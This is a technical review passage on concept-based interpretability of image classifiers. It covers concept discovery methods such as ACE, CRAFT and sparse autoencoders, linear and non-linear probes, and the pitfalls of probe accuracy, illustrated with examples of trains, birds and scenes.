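Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" seems to assume that the network recognises the bed first. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether concepts such as "bed" are easier to recognise than the classes. They trained linear probes for the concepts on a standard network's features and compared them with the scene classifier using normalised average precision. This measure is high when a model ranks the right pictures ahead of the others, and the normalisation makes scores comparable between rare and common labels.

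The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The gap also showed up in individual explanations. Another published method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by these five concepts:

| Concept used to explain "bathroom" | Normalised average precision |
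|---|---|
| toilet | 39.9% |
| shower | 18.8% |
| countertop | 12.6% |
| bathtub | 11.1% |
| screen door | 9.6% |

In each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, at least one of the five main concepts was harder to learn than the class.

A concept need not be easy to learn for the explanation to be correct, although Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it must be. Several unreliable cues can add up to a reliable decision, so a network that recognises toilets, showers and bathtubs only unreliably could still recognise bathrooms better than any of the three. The comparison is also uneven, because all the layers of the scene network were trained on the scenes, whereas the probes used fixed features. Giving the probes features from the scene network itself made no significant difference. The low scores are still a good reason for suspicion, because if a probe detects a concept poorly, its direction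 may mostly reflect things that accompany the concept.

### How many concepts people can handle

Bau and colleagues' method uses 1,197 concepts, and Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112. To find out how many concepts people can work with, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online. Most saw ten pictures each. In three of the four groups, participants ticked the concepts present in each picture from a list of 8, 16 or 32, saw the resulting scores for four classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen. The fourth group saw ten example pictures per class instead of concepts.

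| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses of the network's label | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Random guessing would have given 25% accuracy. The researchers chose only pictures for which ticking every concept correctly would lead to the network's label, so all the lost accuracy came from people misjudging concepts or misreading the scores. The advantage over example pictures is too small to mean much, because the groups had 25 to 50 people and individual results varied widely.

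Participants also chose their preferred explanation length after seeing how many of the network's predictions each length accounted for. Given five options, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. This preference is the main basis for the paper's recommended limit of 32. The recognition task tested no more than 32 concepts, and performance declined gradually up to that number. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and developers looking for a fault might well accept longer lists.

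Later results suggest that lists of about the length people tolerate work almost as well as much longer ones. Akash and colleagues varied the number of concepts per class and scored how far the network's performance fell when they removed the most important ones, with a larger fall earning a higher score. The score was 0.860 with 10 concepts, 0.902 with 25, 0.953 with 50 and 0.956 with 100.

### Clustering image segments

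*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, divides the methods for discovering concepts into those that cluster activations and those that factorise them. ACE is the best-known clustering method. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to a network called Inception-V3 and 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class it works as follows:

1. Take 50 training pictures of the class and cut each into segments of similar colour and texture, three times over: into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments can capture objects, the small ones textures. This gives about 7,250 segments.
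2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activations at a late hidden layer.
3. Group the activation vectors into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its vectors.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre. Discard clusters that are very small or whose segments come from only a few pictures.
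5. Score each remaining cluster by the share of the class's pictures whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the cluster's direction.

People found ACE's clusters coherent. Participants asked to find the odd one out among six segments succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts.

The jersey result came from the scores in the last step. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them. This explains how the network could have learned the link, but the count again reflects only $P(\text{concept} \mid \text{class})$, and players in many other sports wear jerseys too. They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly.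 Jerseys were among the concepts that seemed to be enough, so the network does not need a court or a game in progress to label a picture "basketball". Some frequent concepts were unimportant, such as asphalt, which appears in nearly every picture of a police van. The lettering "Police" was important for that class.

ACE has several weaknesses. It can return duplicates, such as three separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. Fel and colleagues point out that each segment can belong to only one cluster, that the user has to choose the layer, and that the grey filling may affect the activations. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, add that the segmentation does not use the network, so its borders may not match anything the network distinguishes. They also expect isolated crops to produce unusual activations in a network trained on whole scenes. They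 instead run k-means on the activations at each position of the whole image.

### Factorising the activations

CRAFT replaces the clusters with ingredients that can mix. Fel and colleagues start from all pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because they want to explain the network and not the labels. They take rectangular crops, which many networks also meet during training, and enlarge them to full size. For each of $n$ crops they record a layer's $p$ activations, averaged over positions, and stack them into a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. After ReLU, no entry is negative. The method then looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product comes as close as possible to $A$:

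$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

The expression adds up the squared differences between all entries of $A$ and of the product. Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ is a concept, given as a direction in activation space, and $r$ is much smaller than $n$ or $p$. The entry $U_{ij}$ is the amount of concept $j$ in crop $i$. For example, if a layer had three neurons and the concepts were (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a crop with the activations (4, 3, 3) would contain two units of the first concept and one of the second. Because no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them look like parts. To find the concepts in a new image, one keeps $W$ fixed and solves only for the amounts.

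If the crops with the largest amounts of a concept show a mix of different things, CRAFT takes the top 10% of crops for that concept and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer. The reasoning is that late layers merge everything belonging to one class, so an earlier layer may still separate things that a later one has merged. In tests with people, most participants preferred the resulting sub-concepts as a description of a crop.

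To rank the concepts, the method multiplies each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network and observes how the output $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others. The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, once every other multiplier is fixed. It therefore includes effects that concept $i$ has only together with other concepts, which is how non-trivial concepts work.

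The factorisation is generally not unique, and the usual algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum. A second run from a different starting point may return somewhat different concepts, so an analyst should check which ones recur across runs.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT look for a few dozen concepts at most in one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder looks for hundreds or thousands in a whole dataset. It is a small network with one hidden layer that learns to copy an activation vector $e$ by way of a longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero:

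$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b)\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training reduces the difference between $e$ and its copy $\hat e$ while limiting the number of non-zero entries in $z$, either through a penalty or by keeping only the $K$ largest. The method assumes that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which would explain polysemantic neurons. If only a few concepts occur in any one picture, a sparse code might separate them, so that each entry of $z$ represents one concept.

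Nothing in the training ensures that each entry matches one concept a person would recognise. Klotz and colleagues list three known failures. A concept can split, so that one entry responds to stripes and another to bellies where a person would say "striped belly". A general entry can fail to respond to some cases that more specialised entries cover. Two concepts that usually occur together can share one entry.

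Klotz and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on the outputs of two general-purpose vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the entries with attributes that people had annotated on bird pictures. Letting up to three entries together represent one attribute worked better than looking for a single match. On CLIP, every autoencoder still performed well below a linear probe trained on the annotations, so the network's output contains more information about the attributes than the autoencoders isolate. An analyst who finds no entry for "spotted breast" therefore cannot conclude that the network fails to represent it.

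The edited bird pictures provided a stricter test. When an edit makes the breast spotted, the entries matched to "spotted breast" should switch on. For autoencoders that keep the $K$ largest entries, longer codes matched the annotations better, but beyond a moderate length they responded much worse to the edits. Many of the extra matches were apparently coincidences or side effects, so the researchers recommend moderate sizes. They also found that some popular quality scores barely distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one.

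In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly sober result without annotations. They tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset. A language model was given captions of image patches along with one entry's activations. It described what the entry seemed to detect, then used that description to predict the entry's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. All the autoencoders reconstructed their input well, accounting for 89% to 99% of its variance, but their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Different measures of interpretability mostly did not agree.

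The captions were often generic, which may partly explain the poor descriptions. The check against human judgement was also small, covering only 14 pictures, and found a correlation of 0.62 with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Even so, the gap between good copying and poor description is wide enough that accurate copying can't count as evidence that the entries are concepts.

These two studies examined general-purpose networks. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the technique to an aircraft classifier. It draws on earlier work in which researchers argued for also changing an entry and observing the effect, rather than only looking at the images that activate it most.

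### Fixing the words first

In all three approaches the names come last. Akash and colleagues reverse the order in what they call language-anchored decomposition. They begin with the 25 phrases from the language model. To find out where each phrase applies, they draw a small red circle at each of typically 49 positions in a picture and let CLIP compare every circled version with, for example, "a photo of pointy ears". The results form a table $S$ with a row for each position and a column for each phrase. They then factorise the classifier's activations as before, except that $S$ takes the place of $U$ and stays fixed:

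$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \bar A - S W^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

$\bar A$ holds the activations at every position. The method only has to learn the directions $W$, each of which already has a name. CLIP is no longer needed for a new picture because the method reuses $W$ and computes the amounts from the classifier's activations.

On 500 ImageNet classes, removing the most important concepts damaged the network's performance more than with CRAFT (0.902 against 0.808), but less than with FACE (0.939), a 2025 method that doesn't name its concepts. Akash and colleagues attribute the gap with FACE to using only concepts that have names. This seems plausible, since a network may rely on patterns that no phrase in the list describes. When they let the computer learn $S$ as well, the figure fell to 0.507, so the words helped to find directions that matter to the classifier.

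These figures show that the directions matter, but not that their names are accurate. If CLIP actually responds to a cat's whole head when given "pointy ears", the method will learn a direction for cat heads and label it "pointy ears". A set of labelled pictures with and without pointy ears would expose the error.

### Drawing up the list

The following procedure combines the two approaches. It includes concepts that should not matter, because without them there is no way to detect a method that rates every concept as important.

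1. Write down which classes the network has to tell apart, since a concept can be trivial against one alternative and useless against another.
2. Take from an ontology or an expert the concepts that settle each class, then break them into their parts. For TypeA, this gives WarTrain and EmptyTrain first, and then reinforced car, passenger car and empty wagon.
3. Run a discovery method on the pictures that the network assigns to the class, mistakes included, and add every group that several people name in the same way. This is the step that would add jerseys to a list for basketball.
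4. Add a few supposedly irrelevant concepts that are about as common and as easy to see as the others. OpenRoofCar does this job for the trains, and hair colour might do it for basketball players. If the network turns out to use one of them, either the test is faulty or the network has learned a shortcut.
5. Count how often each concept, and each promising pair, occurs inside and outside the class, and label the concepts trivial, non-trivial or irrelevant accordingly. Where a definition exists, it overrides the counts.
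6. Collect positive and negative examples that resemble the training pictures and differ as little as possible apart from the concept. Set some aside for testing, and if possible gather a second set from elsewhere to see whether the results hold.
7. Try to learn each concept from a different, general-purpose network. If that fails too, the examples are probably too few or too inconsistent, and the concept should go. If it succeeds there but fails on the classifier under study, keep the concept, because its absence from the classifier is a finding.

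Researchers can test more than 32 concepts and shorten the list once the tests have shown which ones the network uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit of 32 applies to the concepts a person has to read.

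## Reading a concept from a whole layer

Once the concepts and example pictures are ready, the analyst can look for the concepts in the network. A sensible first step is to train a probe on a whole layer, because many neurons may each encode a small part of a concept.

### Training a linear probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run pictures with and without the concept through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed.
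2. Record one layer's activations for each picture.
3. Train the probe to tell the two sets of activation vectors apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on pictures that played no part in the training.

In a convolutional layer, the analyst first has to turn a stack of activation maps into a vector. d'Aquin lists all the activations, which gives 4,704 numbers for six maps of 28 × 28. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* averages each map, which leaves six numbers. With averages, it doesn't matter where in the picture the concept appears, but the analyst can't tell whether a circle and a double wall belong to the same wagon.

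A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(v \cdot f_l(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation vector of picture $x$ at layer $l$, and $v$ holds the weights. Training adjusts $v$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|Z^+|}\sum_{z \in Z^+} \log \sigma(v \cdot z + b) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Z^-|}\sum_{z \in Z^-} \log\big(1 - \sigma(v \cdot z + b)\big)$$

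where $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are the activation vectors of the positive and negative examples. The expression is large when the probe gives a positive example a low probability or a negative example a high one.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and training ends with $v = (2, -1, 0)$ and $b = -1$. A picture with the activations (3, 1, 5) gets the sum 4 and a probability of 0.98, while one with (1, 2, 4) gets −1 and 0.27. The third neuron makes no difference because its weight is 0. The activation vectors with a sum of zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to $v$. The concept activation vector (CAV) is $v$ scaled to length 1, here (0.89, −0.45, 0). It is the direction in which the probability of the concept rises fastest. Finding the CAV doesn't show whether the concept influences a class score, but Kim and colleagues also use the CAV to test this.

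A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites a finding by Pahde and colleagues that this method is less sensitive to noise than training a classifier.

### High accuracy without the concept

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) follows common practice in treating a probe's success as evidence that the model has learned the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cautions that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

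To measure how serious this problem is, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and buildings, on a late layer of ResNet50, with 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. Every probe classified all its training pictures correctly. This means little, because a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, when the layer has far more activations than training pictures. The average accuracy on new pictures was 81%.

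Next they collected each probe's false positives, which for the horse probe were pictures without a horse. They trained a second probe to separate 50 of these from ordinary negative examples, then tested it on pictures of real horses, none of which were in its training data. Across the 148 concepts, these second probes averaged 74% accuracy, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the original probes. By comparison, the cosine similarity between sink and toilet, two different concepts that often appear in the same room, was 0.44.

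Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept. The experiment probably overstates how much, because the first probe's mistakes determined the second probe's training pictures. The second probe would therefore partly copy the first one's direction even if that direction responded only to horses. But the 74% result does show that a probe trained without any examples of a concept can still score well on it, so an accuracy of 81% alone doesn't establish that a probe has found the concept.

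A probe's accuracy therefore needs a baseline. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probes a program that plays the board game Hex and reports selectivity, a measure from Hewitt and Liang that subtracts the probe's accuracy on a random control from its accuracy on the concept. The paper's negative examples are boards with the same statistics as the positive ones, except that the pieces forming the pattern are in random places. For images, a useful control is to randomly label each class "yes" or "no" and train a probe to predict the label. If a probe learns these random labels as easily as "white breast", its success with "white breast" may only mean that the layer distinguishes bird species.

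### Regions instead of directions

A linear probe can fail to detect a concept even when the layer separates examples that have the concept from those that don't. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training encourages the last hidden layer to place the four animals where flat boundaries can separate them, but a flat boundary need not separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

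For example, a layer with two activations might put tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). The two activations have the same sign for striped animals and opposite signs for the others. No straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four groups right.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure the closeness of two activation vectors with a kernel, a function such as $\kappa(h, h') = e^{-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The concept density at a point $h$ is the average closeness to the positive examples minus the average closeness to the negative ones:

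$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h^+_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h^-_n)$$

With one example per animal, a new picture at (0.8, 1.1) has a density of about 0.45, because it is close to the tiger and far from the rest. A positive density suggests stripes. In practice, the method uses a support vector classifier with the same kernel. This classifier keeps only the examples that determine the boundary, and the concept activation region is the part of the space that it assigns to the concept.

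On handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species, regions were substantially more accurate than linear probes, especially in the deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the share of each class that falls inside a concept's region with the share that people had annotated as having the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. TCAV scores correlated less well, but they measure sensitivity to a concept rather than how often it occurs.

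These results show that regions are good at predicting annotations, but not that the layer represents the concepts separately from the classes. Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts with an unambiguous link to the classes. One concept for digits is "loop", which zeros, sixes, eights and nines normally have, so a probe that can tell the digits apart only has to learn which of them to accept. In the animal example, a region would work just as well for the arbitrary group "tigers or cows". This could also explain why the regions' accuracy tended to rise towards the output, where the classes are easiest to distinguish.

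### Mapping networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite probe for each concept with a separate small neural network, which they call a mapping network. They argue that linear combinations of activations are generally insufficient for concepts such as those in their ontology. They tried both a single neuron, which amounts to a linear probe, and a network with three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. Both take about 10,500 activations from the last, fully connected part of the train classifier.

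The larger design fits about 105,000 weights and constants using 800 training pictures. Any positive result is open to doubt, because a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples could learn to recognise circles and walls itself from any layer that still contains the picture in some form. *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that as a probe becomes more expressive, its success becomes weaker evidence about the model and stronger evidence about the probe.

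A linear probe isn't always the right choice, because the later layers of a network are non-linear and can use a concept that no linear probe finds. The last hidden layer is a special case, because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. If stripes have no direction there, as in the layout with the four animals, no score can depend on stripes as such. A linear probe is therefore the natural test for that layer, while a non-linear probe can test whether the information is present at all. It is sensible to try the linear probe first and to treat any extra accuracy from a larger probe with caution.

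De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for all eleven concepts in each of the three train classifiers. They used the 800 training pictures to train the mapping networks, 200 more to choose between them, and 1,000 to test them, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The mapping networks were usually more accurate for concepts relevant to the classifier's own class than for other concepts. For example, accuracy for ReinforcedCar was highest with the TypeA classifier, and accuracy for RuralTrain was highest with the TypeC classifier.

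The most reassuring result is that the probes couldn't extract OpenRoofCar from any of the three. A roof is about as easy to see as a wall, and the probes had the same design and number of examples as for the other concepts. If the probes had been recognizing the concepts themselves, they should have found open roofs too. But this is only one concept, and several such controls would make the argument stronger.

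The two exceptions to the pattern were LongWagon in the TypeB classifier, which was relevant but apparently redundant, and LongTrain in the TypeC classifier, which was not relevant but seems to have been learned from a bias in the data. A mapping network could read LongWagon with 98% accuracy from the TypeC classifier, which has to rule out long wagons to identify a RuralTrain. A concept's place in the definition therefore doesn't determine whether the network represents it, since the network may have learned a different way to identify the same class.

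De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also compared their mapping networks, which detect concepts from a classifier's activations, with ordinary convolutional networks trained directly on the images. They did this for the four relevant concepts that were easiest to read from each classifier, choosing the convolutional networks from 22 designs. The mapping networks typically did better, particularly with few examples. This suggests that the classifiers had already learned much of what is needed to detect the concepts.

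To see what the mapping networks (probes) responded to, the researchers moved a grey square across each picture and recorded how the probe's output changed. In a train with two long wagons, the output for LongWagon fell only when the square partly covered both. The researchers made 1,200 such maps and judged by eye that they could fully understand 94% of them. This supports the claim that the probes respond to the right wagons, but the probes could instead be responding to the train's class. If the square hides a WarTrain's only passenger car, the train is no longer visibly a WarTrain, so a probe that merely copied the TypeA signal would react in the same place.

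*RevelioNN*, by Agafonov and Ponomarev, describes a software library that also offers a single mapping network for all the concepts. The network takes activations from every chosen layer, so there is no need to search for the best one. Its training can include the logical relations between concepts. This may improve the predictions, but it makes them harder to interpret as evidence of what the activations contain, because the network may predict one concept from another rather than from the activations.

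### How many activations a concept takes

Most concepts can be read from fewer than ten thousand activations. To find a smaller set, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite devised a procedure called Input Reduce. It starts at the layer nearest the output and trains a mapping network on all of that layer's activations. It then repeatedly removes the least important 20% and trains again. After several rounds without improvement, it moves one layer back and combines that layer's activations with the best set so far. It stops when a whole layer brings no improvement.

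| Classifier | Concept | Settles the class alone? | Accuracy with all activations | Accuracy with selected activations | Activations selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeA | WarTrain | yes | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| TypeA | EmptyTrain | yes | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| TypeA | ReinforcedCar | no | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |
| TypeA | FreightWagon | no | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| TypeB | PassengerTrain | yes | 94.9% | 94.3% | 1,107 |
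| TypeB | LongTrain | no | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| TypeB | FreightTrain | no | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| TypeB | FreightWagon | no | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 |
| TypeC | RuralTrain | yes | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |
| TypeC | MixedTrain | yes | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |
| TypeC | LongWagon | no | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12 |
| TypeC | FreightWagon | no | 94.6% | 95.0% | 519 |

Trivial concepts, which guarantee a class on their own, tended to need fewer activations, but with large exceptions. WarTrain and PassengerTrain are both trivial, yet the set selected for WarTrain contained 4 activations and the set for PassengerTrain contained 1,107. ReinforcedCar, which doesn't determine the class on its own, also needed only 4. The classifier seems to matter at least as much as the concept's logical role. All four concepts in the TypeB classifier needed more than 500 activations, and FreightWagon needed over four times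 as many in that classifier as in either of the other two. The three classifiers also have different architectures, which may explain part of this difference.

The definitions suggest another part of the explanation. A TypeA train is either a WarTrain or an EmptyTrain, never both, so "WarTrain" means the same as "TypeA but not EmptyTrain". A probe can therefore identify a WarTrain from the class signal and a signal for emptiness. A TypeB train can be both a PassengerTrain and a LongFreightTrain, for example if it has two passenger cars and two freight wagons. Knowing that a train is TypeB and a LongFreightTrain doesn't determine whether it is also a PassengerTrain. The TypeB classifier can work without that information, because either concept is enough to make a train TypeB.

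Input Reduce may keep more activations than necessary. It accepts a smaller set only if that set does at least as well on the 200 validation pictures, so a single picture can make it keep hundreds of additional activations. Perhaps PassengerTrain could have been read almost as well from 100 activations as from 1,107. Other activations may also carry the same information, so a small set does not show that the concept is found only there. But small sets make the reading more convincing. With four inputs, even the larger mapping network has only about 110 weights and constants, which gives it little capacity to do the recognition itself.

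### Self-organizing maps

All the probes described so far need negative examples, and most need separate training for each concept. D'Aquin instead trains one self-organizing map per layer and uses it for every concept. The map is a grid, here of 15 × 15 units, and each unit has its own point in activation space. For each activation vector, the training algorithm finds the unit with the nearest point and moves that point closer to the vector. It also moves the points of neighbouring units on the grid, but by less. After training on many pictures, similar activation vectors map to the same unit or nearby ones.

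The next step is to count. Let $Q_i$ be the share of all pictures whose nearest unit is $i$, and $P_i$ the same share among pictures with the concept. d'Aquin compares the two distributions using relative entropy:

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The result is 0 if pictures with the concept are spread over the grid like all the others, and rises as they cluster in places where other pictures are rare. They can form several separate clusters, so the method could also handle the striped animals. d'Aquin tried three other measures, but only relative entropy rose consistently towards the output for both classes of his test network, as one would expect when the concepts are the classes themselves. The method doesn't give a yes-or-no answer for an individual picture, so it has no accuracy score.

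In one of his examples, a network estimates people's ages from photographs, with an average error of 6.4 years. On average, ethnic groups scored higher than genders. d'Aquin takes this as a sign that ethnicity matters more to the model than gender, but adds that different age distributions in the dataset might be responsible. Group size may also affect the comparison, since smaller groups can reach higher scores. Because $Q$ includes the concept's own pictures, a concept that makes up a share $s$ of the data can score at most $\log(1/s)$. Using natural logarithms, this maximum is 0.69 for half of the data and 2.30 for a tenth.

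Small groups also tend to score higher by chance. d'Aquin's dataset of painters' biographies includes 151 French painters. If all painters were spread evenly over the 225 units, 151 painters drawn at random would score about 0.8, simply because they would leave about half the units empty. The two classes that the network was trained to distinguish scored between 0.039 and 0.52. To correct for this, one can draw random groups of the same size as the concept and check whether the concept scores higher than they do.

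### Which layer to read

Ponomarev and Agafonov, in *Ontology Concept Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, trained nine classifiers on the trains, using three architectures for each of the three types, and then trained mapping networks on individual layers. They measured success by ROC AUC, the probability that a mapping network gives a higher score to a random picture with the concept than to one without it (chance is 0.5). The larger design did better, but most of the relevant concepts were readable from some layer even with the single-neuron design, so linear probes worked better than de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's argument would suggest.

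Concepts close to the class, such as EmptyTrain for TypeA, were easiest to read near the output. But in ResNet-18, a standard network, the probe's score for "has an empty wagon" rose up to layer 14 and then fell as EmptyTrain became easy to read. Ponomarev and Agafonov's explanation is that the earlier layers detect empty wagons to work out whether the whole train is empty, after which the network no longer needs the simpler concept. Someone who had probed only the last layer could have concluded that the network barely represents empty wagons.

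For most concepts, the score had roughly one peak across the layers. Ponomarev and Agafonov use this to shorten the search, since each test can take dozens of minutes. They start with the concepts nearest to the class in the ontology and search backwards from the output until the score stops improving. For the parts of a concept, they start at the layer where the concept was easiest to read. In their example with TypeA, this found the best layer for every concept after testing 23 of 50 combinations of concept and layer. The search can fail if a score has two peaks or if a part is easiest to read in a later layer than the whole concept. *Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) also chooses the layer automatically, but by how informative and how regular its activations are with respect to the concept.

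The layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily where the network stores the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of language models, criticises the common practice of probing many layers and reporting the best for confusing the two. The same problem arises with image classifiers. If each layer receives only the output of the layer before, it can't contain any information about the picture that the previous layer lacked. The rising score for empty wagons therefore means that the information became easier to read, not that it first appeared at layer 14. When the score later falls, the network may have discarded the information or only made it harder to extract. Trying many layers also favours lucky results, so the final accuracy should be measured on pictures that weren't used to choose the layer.

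*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* compares each layer with the data. Its method, BAGEL, first computes how often concept $c$ occurs in pictures of class $y$, with CLIP deciding which pictures show it if nobody has labelled them. It then computes the same frequency as a linear probe reads it from layer $l$:

$$p_{\text{data}}(c \mid y) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_y}, \qquad p^{(l)}_{\text{model}}(c \mid y) = \frac{1}{N_y} \sum_{x \text{ in } y} g_l\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

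$N_y$ is the number of pictures in the class, $N_{y,c}$ is the number of those that show the concept, and $g_l$ is the probe's predicted probability. BAGEL marks a concept as common if its frequency reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. For a ResNet50 that distinguishes red foxes from kit foxes, "grassland" and "white underside" were common in the data but not in the layer's readings, while "brown" and "forest" were common only in the readings. The paper treats such cases as model biases that are absent from the data and may come from spurious correlations the network learned.

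This interpretation needs a further check. A network can't add forests to pictures, so an excess in the readings means that the probe detects forests in pictures that have none. This may happen because the network associates the class with forests, as the paper suggests, but the probe's training can produce the same result. BAGEL gives pictures with and without the concept equal total weight, however rare the concept is. If a concept occurs in 10% of pictures and the layer contains no trace of it, the probe will assign every picture a probability of about 0.5, and the reading will reach the threshold. The comparison is more useful for concepts that the probe can detect accurately on new pictures.

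### When the probe reads the class

Every trained classifier represents at least its own class, most clearly near the output. If a concept often accompanies the class, a probe can predict the concept from the class signal alone. How misleading the probe's accuracy is then depends on its training data, which De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, remark has received little attention in research.

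Suppose a concept occurs in 90% of the pictures of a class and 10% of the others, and the test set contains 500 of each. Compare a probe that only copies the class with one that detects the concept itself, though imperfectly:

| Test pictures | Number | Correct if the probe copies the class | Correct if the probe detects the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, with concept | 450 | 100% | 90% |
| Class, without concept | 50 | 0% | 90% |
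| Others, with concept | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Others, without concept | 450 | 100% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

Both probes are 90% accurate, well above the 50% expected by chance in a set where half the pictures contain the concept, but the copying probe has not detected the concept at all. In general, if the test set has as many pictures from the class as from outside it, the class alone predicts the concept with an accuracy of $(a + 1 - b)/2$, where $a > 1/2$ is the share of pictures in the class that contain the concept and $b < 1/2$ is the share outside it. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the concept only if it exceeds this number.

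To fix this, the analyst can test the probe separately within each class, where every picture has the same class label, so the label can't help the probe. Plain accuracy is still misleading, because the copying probe is right on 90% of the 500 pictures in the class where it always answers "present". A better measure is the average of the probe's accuracy on pictures with the concept and its accuracy on pictures without it. In both classes, this average is 50% for the copying probe and 90% for the probe that detects the concept.

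The training pictures also need to include equal numbers from all four groups, so that the class doesn't help predict the concept. Otherwise, a probe may learn the class instead and fail the test within classes, even if the layer represents the concept. The two mixed groups, pictures of the class without the concept and other pictures with it, provide the evidence and are usually the hardest to find. With only 50 test pictures in a group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

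A subtler form of copying can occur within a class, because the class score varies from picture to picture. A basketball picture without a jersey may get a lower score for "basketball" than one with a jersey, and a probe could use that difference to detect jerseys. To check for this, the analyst can train a second probe on the class score alone and test it the same way; the layer's probe should do clearly better.

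These tests would help with LongTrain in the TypeC classifier. If 95% of TypeC trains and 45% of the others were long, the class alone would predict length with 75% accuracy. A higher accuracy would suggest that the probe detects more than the class, but only comparing long and short trains within each type would show how much more. The result for ReinforcedCar in the TypeA classifier is less doubtful. A train with a reinforced car and only freight wagons isn't TypeA, so the class is a poor guide to whether a train has a reinforced car, and a probe that only copied the class signal would be unlikely to reach 99.5% accuracy.

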